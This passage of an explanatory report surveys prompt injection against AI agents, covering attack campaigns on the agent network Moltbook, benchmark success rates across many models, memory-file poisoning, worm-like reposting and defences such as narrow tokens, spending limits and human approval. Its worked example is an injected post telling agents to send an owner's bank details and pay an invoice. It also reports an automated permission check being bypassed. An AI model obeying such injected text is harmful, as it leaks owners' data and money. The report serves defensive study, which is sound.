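The highest-scoring post had 730,718 upvotes, but the data includes only 27,269 agents. That is about 27 votes per agent, which the flaw in the voting system made possible. Without the four highest-scoring posts, the average for attack posts falls from 309 to at most 136, and it could be below the average of 51 for other posts.

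Researchers also inflated some vote counts. Zenity Labs reports that one of its campaign posts received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from its own accounts. The Tenable researcher built a tool that could upvote random comments. These votes made little difference to the site as a whole, but they show how easily a person can make a post look popular with agents.

Comment counts have a different weakness. Some posts stayed at the top of the feed for weeks, so the same agents kept returning to them and could comment each time. Every comment added to the count, whereas a second upvote from the same agent normally cancelled the first. Zenity Labs thinks this explains why some posts had more than 113,000 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that Moltbook's checklist for agents included commenting but, at first, not upvoting. A post may therefore have many comments only because it was near the top of the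 feed when agents ran through the checklist.

The scores are therefore evidence that somebody could increase exposure to attack posts, but not that agents approved of the posts or obeyed them.

### Testing on strangers' agents

Neither Zenity Labs nor Tenable describes asking the agents' owners for permission. Asking would have been difficult, since Moltbook doesn't publish a way to reach every owner, and it might have changed the result. But the owners paid for the model's work, and their agents took instructions from researchers the owners had never heard of.

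Zenity Labs limited the harm by only getting agents to visit a link. The researchers say they didn't try to run commands, take data or use the agents' other tools. The visits revealed IP addresses, which the researchers used to place agents on a public map. This intrusion was small and probably defensible, given what the researchers learned about the site. Tenable's attempt to get agents to run a command is harder to defend, because Tenable doesn't explain in its post what the command would have done on a stranger's computer.

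Studies that only read public posts avoid most of these problems. Manik and Wang say their data contains no human-written text or personal data, but the replies to Tenable included owners' names. 10a Labs said it would destroy any sensitive data it had collected by accident. It also said it had measured what agents were exposed to, not whether anyone had compromised them.

More dangerous requests should be tested on agents whose owners have agreed to the test. For *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents set up for the study, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands, so the researchers could study serious failures, but no stranger's files were at risk.

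## Laboratory tests of how often agents obey injected instructions

In laboratory tests, unlike in the trials on Moltbook, researchers know what each model read and can check what it did next. The measured rates of obedience range from almost never to almost always. When Khodayari and colleagues showed 13 models injected text from real websites, the models obeyed it in fewer than 2% of trials. Attacks written to hijack agents succeed more often. Their published success rates against the best models of autumn 2026 run from 0.2% to about 10%, and half of the attacks succeed against some other current models. The tests differ so much in method that their rates are hard to compare.

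### Injected text from real websites

After counting injection attempts on the web, Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey them. They randomly chose 100 attempts with different wordings, each on its own page, and had every model summarise every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. They read each output to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

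Plain text is the page with its code removed. The HTML version keeps the code, including comments and hidden elements, and the raw response also includes the server's headers. A snapshot is an outline of the page as a browser displays it.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

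The models obeyed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The three smallest models obeyed in 8.0% of their plain-text trials, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed-source models obeyed in five of 800 trials, and all or nearly all of those five used plain text.

Page structure probably helps because it shows where a sentence came from. In HTML, an instruction inside a comment or an invisible element still has the code that hides it, which suggests that the author didn't mean visitors to read it. Stripping the page to plain text removes that code and leaves the instruction among the ordinary paragraphs.

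Some of the apparent benefit comes from failed runs, because HTML and raw responses often exceeded the amount of text a model could take in. Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating those failures as resistance. But the failures explain only a small part of the difference. Without them, the rate would be about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, well below the 3.9% for plain text.

The plain-text rate may also be too low. Stripping a page to plain text normally removes its headers and comments, so some of the 100 attempts may never have reached the models.

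The closed-source models pointed out the injected text in 25.1% of trials and the small models in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

None of these models had tools, so obeying could only produce a bad summary, which is all that most injected text on websites seems meant to achieve. A model that follows an injected instruction to write its summary in German might still refuse to send its owner's password to a stranger. The 1.6% is also not the share of real encounters in which a model would obey, because the sample gave each wording equal weight. The request for random numbers that appears on hundreds of hosts counted the same as a request that appears on only one.

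### Purpose-built attacks on OpenClaw

WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web-browsing agents, found that even leading ones fell for simple injections written by people. To get more realistic conditions than simulated websites and mailboxes, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a rented server for *LivePI*. They connected it to test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance.

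Their 169 attacks had five goals: stealing protected information, changing security settings, fetching or running unsafe code, sending out a summary of the inbox, and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. This excluded accidents unrelated to the attack and cases where the agent started to obey but failed or stopped. A language model judged each run, and the researchers looked for evidence such as a sent email or a payment when a successful attack would leave it.

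Between 18 and 50 of the 169 attacks succeeded (10.7% to 29.6%), depending on which of five models ran the agent. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Kimi K2.5, all of which now have successors.

Fifteen of the attacks were messages in group chats, which Zhao and colleagues report were "uniformly successful" with all five models. If all 15 worked every time, only three of the other 154 attacks (about 2%) succeeded against the most resistant model, and 35 (23%) succeeded against the least resistant. Group chats would then account for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on the most resistant model.

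The chat results may partly reflect how the agents' software handles messages. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent's software can pass a group message to the model in a role meant for instructions. A model that correctly gives more weight to that role would then be more likely to obey a stranger in the chat. An agent receives a Moltbook post as the result of a fetch, which is more like how it receives the web pages, emails and documents in the other attacks. The 2% to 23% range is therefore a better guide to how those five models would handle a malicious post, although real posts would rarely be as carefully written as the test attacks.

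Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that filters what the model reads and checks each tool request before the software runs it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1.00% of 899 tool requests during harmless work. They designed the defence around these attacks and don't claim it would stop other attacks.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. Their 205 test cases cover OpenClaw and five related products. The average success rate exceeded 65% for tasks that involve exploring a computer or network for weaknesses.

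Most of this seems to test whether an agent will help someone who is already giving it orders, which is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection. The 13 categories follow the stages of a break-in, from gathering information to disrupting a business, and none of them is injection. Wang and colleagues mainly describe harmful requests to the agent, some of them presented as debugging or diagnosis. Such cases show what a hijacked agent might do, but not how easily a web page could hijack it.

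With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw completed 8.33% of the tasks that involved spreading to other machines, while KimiClaw, a cloud service based on OpenClaw, completed 66.67%. These figures fit one and eight successes in 12 cases, so the test was small. Still, as with the group chats, the software around the model seems to affect the results a great deal.

### Results for current models

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and slightly less often against two related models. Its direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

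OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attacks' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The rest of the GPT-6 family is less resistant. October figures in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, work out to success rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna. Cross took the figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, so they are third-hand. If they are right and the test did not change, GPT-6 Luna is more vulnerable than GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a rate of 2.94%.

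OpenAI also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions to attack AI agents. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

One of OpenAI's other tests is unusually close to the situation on Moltbook. The agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, and could find a simulated message board with posts encouraging it to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The user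 in the test also hadn't asked the agent to read posts, whereas the owner of an agent on Moltbook has.

Injected instructions can also spread between agents in laboratory tests. According to Cross, OpenAI found attacks that made agents in simulated environments pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into their emails, files and Slack posts. Greshake and colleagues warned about this kind of worm in 2023. Cross gives no success rate for these attacks.

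Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan. According to Zhao and colleagues, the benchmark came from a public competition with 1.8 million submissions, and most of it remains private to discourage misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own coding tests, where an attacker could adapt across 200 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 0.41% for Mythos 5, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

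PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models from several developers in one test. PromptArmor, a security company, took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones it had seen in its security work. The goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Here are nine of the 22 models:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
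|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor has an interest in reporting high rates, because alarming results help sell security services. It advertises FrontierBreach as the benchmark with the most successful attacks on leading models. This interest gives reason to doubt that the average of 34.9% across the benchmark's original 21 models reflects ordinary risk, though less reason to doubt the ranking, since the company has no obvious stake in which model comes first.

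The sample is small, though. The percentages are all consistent with 210 runs per model, probably five runs on each of 42 test cases. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be five successful runs, which could all have come from the same case. If they did, the true uncertainty is larger than the published margins, which are already wide enough that models ranked next to each other near the top could easily swap places.

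The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The owner of an OpenClaw agent chooses which model runs it, and this choice seems to affect the risk greatly. Newer versions aren't always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was hijacked more often than Kimi K3.

### Why the tests disagree

Four of these tests included both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of test matters.

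| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| FrontierBreach | 33.3% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra did better than Sol in all four tests, which is good evidence that it is more resistant. But Sol's failure rate varies from under 4% to 52% depending on the test. In PromptArmor's test, Sol failed more than three times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, which failed 10.0% of the time. Comparing that 10.0% with Sol's 3.77% in OpenAI's test would wrongly suggest that Sol was safer.

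The results disagree partly because tests count attempts differently. Some report the share of single attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts does. SuperAlign reports that in Anthropic's tests of an older Claude Opus agent that operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The kind of work also matters, since the rate in a constrained coding task was zero even after 200 attempts.

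The attacker's skill is just as important. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%.

Fixed attacks are the fairest way to compare models because every model gets the same text. But they become outdated as developers train models to resist them, and OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass. Adaptive attackers revise an attack after each failure. Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare, because a stronger attacker raises every model's rate of obeying injected instructions, but they better show what a determined person could achieve.

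The goals also differ. Khodayari and colleagues counted a summary in German as compliance, whereas LivePI counted an attempted theft only if the agent actually sent out the information or money. Only some tests include the developer's other safeguards. In the tests SuperAlign describes, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attack attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. A real breach also requires an agent to come across an attack, which always happens in the tests.

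### How small rates accumulate

An agent that rarely obeys injected instructions can still fail often if it reads many of them. If it obeys with probability c at each of n independent exposures, the chance that it obeys at least once is 1 − (1 − c)^n. When c is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 exposures.

| Chance of obeying per exposure | After 10 exposures | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
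| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Exposures build up slowly because most posts and pages contain no injection attempt. About 0.35% of Moltbook posts contain one, so an agent that reads 25 random posts a day has about 32 exposures a year and takes just over three years to reach 100. If it has a 1% chance of obeying at each exposure, its chance of obeying at least once in a year is 27%. For an agent that opens 100 random web pages a day, the yearly chance is about 0.3%.

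These sums are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often agents obey the injected instructions they actually meet on Moltbook. Rates measured with purpose-built attacks would overstate compliance with crude requests for upvotes, but could understate it for an attacker who tests a post in private and publishes only a version that works.

The formula also assumes that exposures are independent, and the figures for the older Claude Opus agent show that they often aren't. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios by the eighth attempt, and in almost 100% long before the 200th. Instead, all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. Some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, which the average doesn't show.

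Suppose a model obeys 1% of injection attempts because one attempt in 100 always works on it and the rest never do. An agent that reads 100 different random attempts has about a 63% chance of obeying at least one, but an agent that reads the same random attempt 100 times has only a 1% chance, because the result is the same each time.

This kind of dependence means that many agents in a network can fail at once. If 1,000 agents run on that model and all read the same attempt, either all of them obey it or none do, depending on whether it is the one that works. The average is still ten agents per attempt. Real agents would behave less uniformly because they have different instructions and histories, but a popular post that worked on a popular model could still affect a large number of them within hours.

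### Training models to resist injection

Developers can reduce the compliance rate by training models on attacks. They run an automated attacker against a model, collect the attacks that succeed, and reward the model for completing the user's task without following the injected text. OpenAI has used GPT-Red in this way. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

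A model may become more resistant to the attacks it was trained on than to others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red. The drop was smaller but still substantial in outside tests, a factor of three in Gray Swan's and four in PromptArmor's. Different test methods could explain some of the gap, but it is also what one would expect if Astra had become especially good at resisting GPT-Red.

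A study from November 2026 found that a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee better training. Zorz (2026) describes the study in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

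The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection had a highest hijacking rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried.

Their explanation is that an attack tool keeps reusing a trick once it works. Both tools have checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so a reworded copy of an old attack can pass as a new one. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and learns little about others.

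This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The two rates are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. Chance could almost explain that gap in a single comparison, but the pattern repeated, which makes chance less likely. The collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. A cleaner test would be to add attacks to one collection and check whether the model got worse.

The result comes from comparing two trained copies of the model, so it does not show that training on more attacks makes a model more vulnerable than it was before. Both copies had probably improved, since the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against the untrained model.

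The same team built a system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. This check addresses a common side effect of training, in which an agent learns to abandon its task whenever it reads something suspicious. Such an agent is hard to hijack but not very useful, and anyone could stop it from working by placing suspicious text where the agent will read it.

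On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained with PIPETTE. One of them, Qwen3-4B, completed slightly more tasks without attacks after training, 64.95% compared with 61.86% for the original. This is consistent with a difference of three tasks out of 97, so the safer conclusion is that training did no harm. Attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded more often than the ready-made attacks, on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks across the three models tested this way.

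## How access to credentials raises the cost of a hijacking

An agent that follows injected instructions can do only what its tools and credentials allow. The result could be anything from a bad summary to an emptied bank account. Owners can therefore reduce the damage by restricting the agent's access, even if it follows injected instructions just as often. Small tests suggest this works, but most ways of restricting access make the agent less useful.

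### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

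Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and couldn't separate the authority it got from each. He recommended capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, a user would have had to supply one for the output file, and nobody would have given that user one for the billing records.

An agent can misuse its permissions in much the same way. If the post about slugs gets Ines's agent to send an email, the post's author has used her authority without stealing her key or knowing it exists. Changing the key, the usual response to a theft, wouldn't help, because the agent would get the new one. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take.

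Hardy's solution is harder to apply to agents. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each. A model generates every request from its whole context, so the request alone doesn't show whether Ines or the slug post prompted it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) therefore treats every tool the model can see as part of its standing authority and proposes offering risky tools only when the task needs them.

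### One injected sentence, four agents

Suppose the slug post contains a sentence telling any AI agent that reads it to find its owner's bank details, send them to a stranger and pay a small invoice. Four agents read it, and each obeys as far as it can.

| What the agent can do | What happens | Ines's likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise pages | The summary is wrong and may urge Ines to pay the invoice | None, unless she believes it |
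| Also read her mail | The agent finds her bank details and includes them in its answer to her | Usually none, since only she sees the answer |
| Also send messages | The stranger receives her bank details | Privacy, and perhaps money later |
| Also pay and run commands | The invoice gets paid, and her files and other accounts are within reach | Money, files and access to other services |

An agent that can only read mail may still be able to leak data. In some apps, displaying an image or a link in the agent's answer is enough to send information to another server.

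Permission to run commands is the most dangerous kind because it can include most of the others. A command can read files, use keys saved on the computer and contact other machines. But a programmer's agent is of little use without this permission. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* that an agent able to install software must also be able to download and run other people's code.

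### Willison's condition and Meta's Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. A single email tool can provide all three, since anybody can send the owner a message.

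Willison observes that companies usually fix such weaknesses in their own products by blocking the way data gets out. Users who combine tools from several companies don't get that protection. He also distrusts filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook meets Willison's condition almost from the start. It reads strangers' posts and can publish its own, and by default its heartbeat runs in the same session as its conversations with the owner. Some private data is therefore at risk even before the owner connects a mailbox, which adds more.

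Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants human supervision or another reliable check on the agent.

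Meta's main example is an email assistant that a spam message could hijack to steal private data. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. Each option would block the theft but make the assistant less useful. For instance, an assistant that ignores unknown senders would miss a message from a new customer.

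Meta also allows an agent's access to change partway through a session. The agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Cutting off communication prevents a leak, but any injected text the agent read on the web is still in its context and could lead it to edit or delete files in those systems if it has permission to.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his own condition covers only data theft. He later updated the post to object that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and changing state as "safe". He was right to object, because a Moltbook agent with no private data can still spread an injection by reposting it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

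### Memory and reposting

OpenClaw starts every session by loading certain files, including notes about the owner, instructions on how to behave, and skills. The agent can edit these files, so injected text that gets into one of them can outlast the post it came from.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the local file system and a test account on the payment service Stripe. They altered one type of file and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that would lead to harm if the agent trusted the alteration. The 12 possible harms included sending out a passport scan and issuing refunds without review.

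Across four models, the harmful action succeeded in an average of 24.6% of cases with unaltered files and 64% to 74% with altered files, depending on the type of file. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate rose from 10.0% to 44.2%. The researchers planted the false notes by messaging the agent directly, so these figures measure how much damage an altered file can do, not how often a stranger's post could alter one.

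Another defense tested was telling the agent to wait for its owner's approval before editing its notes or instructions. Malicious edits fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but legitimate ones fell from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. An owner could presumably approve the legitimate edits by hand, but would soon find it annoying to be asked every time the assistant needed to remember something.

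Reposting spreads an injection to other agents instead of prolonging its effect on one. Zenity notes that security staff would have no malicious file to quarantine, because the injection would travel in ordinary posts. How far it spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them follow its instructions.

Suppose that 0.5% of the agents that read an injection obey it, and that each of those publishes one new copy. If 100 new agents read each copy, every hijacking leads to half a further hijacking on average. The total, including the original, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two hijackings for every original one. At 200 new readers per copy, each hijacking leads to one more on average. Above 200, the injection keeps spreading until it runs short of new readers or somebody removes the posts.

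### A worked example of expected loss

The following formula gives a rough idea of the cost of injected text aimed at agents that can pay:

expected loss = exposures × compliance rate × loss reachable

In a hypothetical case, agents read an injected request for money 1,000 times and obey it 0.5% of the time, which results in five hijackings. Together, these could cost up to $10,000 if each account has a $2,000 spending limit, but no more than $250 if the limit is $50.

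Lowering the spending limit takes an owner a few minutes and reduces the maximum loss by a factor of 40. To achieve the same reduction by training, a developer would have to lower the compliance rate from 0.5% to 0.0125%, which is more than twice the improvement that OpenAI measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

An agent that reads 25 random Moltbook posts a day has an estimated 32 or so exposures a year, as calculated earlier. If it complies 0.5% of the time, the expected number of hijackings is 0.16 a year, and the expected annual loss is up to $320 with the higher limit and up to $8 with the lower one. These figures are probably too high, because most of the attempts that researchers describe on Moltbook don't ask for money, and a model may comply less often with a request for money than with a request for an upvote.

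A spending limit needs to cover total spending, because an agent limited to $50 per payment can still lose $2,000 in 40 payments. Even a monthly limit of $50 allows a loss of $600 a year if a false note in the agent's memory makes it pay every month. A spending limit also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting a photo collection or leaking a medical letter.

Willison recommends a similar precaution for programmers whose agents can see keys to paid services. The keys should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

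### Narrow and short-lived permissions

A token is a credential that software presents with each request. A broad token might allow any action in a mailbox, while a narrow one might allow only reading a single folder. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) compared the two by recording a request from a hijackable model and submitting it unchanged with each kind of token, so that neither would look safer just because the model happened to behave better that time.

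The test covered five small models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. With broad access tokens, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions the models made after reading injected text led to a harmful action, depending on the model. The models were hijacked just as often with narrow tokens, but none of these decisions led to a harmful action because the service refused the requests.

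A result of zero is expected because the harmful requests were outside the permissions that Hagverdiyev had written for each task. It is harder to say who would write those permissions for an ordinary owner. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a phone app has a developer who can decide what it needs, whereas an agent often has only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

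Narrow tokens also can't stop misuse of an action they allow. An agent with permission to pay a particular bill could pay it twice. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem with OAuth, the standard many websites use to give other software access. OAuth can grant permission to make transfers, but not permission to transfer $100 to Bob and nothing else.

Their system, PAuth, works out the specific permissions from the user's request. According to Hagverdiyev, it flagged all 634 malicious requests in its test and asked the user about them. It let 71 of 100 ordinary tasks run without interruption, and all 100 after the researchers made the wording more precise. Users therefore have to either write more careful requests or answer more questions.

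Permissions can also expire as soon as the agent has used them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model that had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the conversation in a simulated mailbox. After the agent sent the approved email, an injected delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second one to a stranger. The agent sent the second email in all nine runs when it still had permission to send, and in none of the three when that permission had expired. It completed its proper task in every run.

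This was a single task with very few runs, and the permission each step would need was known in advance. Dividing up permissions this way is easy for "Send this reply" but not for "Look after my calendar and take part in the gardening community", because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will have to do.

### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to have one model with no tools read strangers' text, and another model use the tools without seeing that text. The reading model might pass on only a topic from a fixed list and a score from one to five. The slug post's author could still influence the score, but couldn't use it to pass on an instruction to send an email. A free-form summary could include that instruction.

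Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a prominent design that separates the two jobs. Willison called it a promising new direction after more than two years of what he considered alarmingly little progress.

Having the agent write a plan before it starts is a much weaker form of separation. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each. The average attack success rate was 79% for agents that planned first and 91% for those that decided each step as they went, though one of the four models did no better with a plan. The plan was only guidance, so a hijacked model could still depart from it. Strict separation would require software to enforce the plan.

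An agent with a fixed plan can't easily adapt to what it reads. If it learns from a booking page that the museum requires a different form, it may have to stop. For some tasks, the plan can't be separated from the text at all. An owner who asks an agent to do whatever the plumber requests in an email wants it to follow someone else's instructions.

OpenClaw can run the heartbeat in a separate session, which gives a little of this protection with almost no drawbacks, though it doesn't by itself take away the agent's tools.

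### Human approval

Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, but Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent accept 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than real owners would, but the decline fits the idea that people stop reading the requests.

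An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has since made this check the default for many users, so it had a reason to want a favourable comparison. A separate outside test gives little evidence of what the check adds. None of 720 injection attempts against Claude models succeeded with the check on, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it. A few weeks later, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past the check about 80% of the time.

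Shan and colleagues tested an approval system on OpenClaw, with 47 attack scenarios and six models. The share of attacks stopped ranged from 17% to 83% across the models without the system, and from 19% to 92% with it. The system hardly helped at the lower end, probably because it can ask for approval only when it recognises that an action is risky.

Asking owners for approval less often may work better. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. An owner who has to approve only payments and messages to new recipients might well read each request. But the agent would have to wait for an answer, which defeats much of the purpose of having it work overnight. Meta concedes that approval works poorly for background tasks.

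### Limits on outgoing traffic

Willison thinks that, of his three abilities, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting that began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, takes roughly this approach. It restricts browsing to saved copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits connections to other services. The software enforces these limits as fixed rules, so injected text can't change them, though it might change a model's behavior.

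OpenAI gives no figures for how much theft the setting prevents. It warns that injected text can still spoil an answer and that data may get out through connected apps. Researchers have also found ways to send data out through websites on permitted lists.

Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful because it turns off agent mode and deep research. Much of the protection therefore comes from no longer having an agent. OpenAI describes the setting as "not necessary for most users" and intends it for people with sensitive data.

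Google uses less drastic limits in its office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, URL sanitization, and rules about which tools an agent can use in sequence. Google can update these faster than it can retrain a model, but Gavish doesn't report how well each one works.

Limiting an agent's network traffic works poorly on Moltbook because agents must be able to publish to take part, and a public comment can leak private information as easily as an email can. Blocking every other site would prevent an agent from downloading malware from those sites, but it could still post its owner's address on Moltbook.

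### Why owners grant broad access anyway

People give agents broad access because it makes them useful, which is the obvious objection to all these defences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says developers are tempted to hand over many tools and credentials at the start because an agent's value lies in its flexibility. Users behave similarly. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

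The objection is strong against measures that interrupt people all day or switch off the agent's main functions. It is much weaker against a spending limit, which an owner notices only when the agent tries to exceed it. It also doesn't justify giving an agent access that its job never requires, such as access to a bank account for an agent that discusses slugs.

Ines could run two agents, a gardening agent with only a Moltbook key and another that manages her calendar and never reads strangers' posts. This would be less convenient, because she would have to copy a tip about when to plant beans into her calendar herself. She would also need to isolate the agents from each other. If both ran under the same account on her computer and the gardening agent could run commands, it might be able to read the other agent's keys.

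## Reported incidents and disclosed weaknesses involving credentials

In two public cases, an AI agent appears to have followed instructions in a stranger's text, and somebody lost money or a key as a result. In May 2026, a payment bot sent a stranger cryptocurrency worth between $155,000 and $200,000, most of which was returned. In February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of a programming tool. Researchers have also shown that several other products could leak private data, and Moltbook left about 1.5 million agents' keys publicly accessible, but nobody is known to have exploited those weaknesses. The small number of known cases could mean that the danger is small or that most thefts go unnoticed.

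### Confirmed losses

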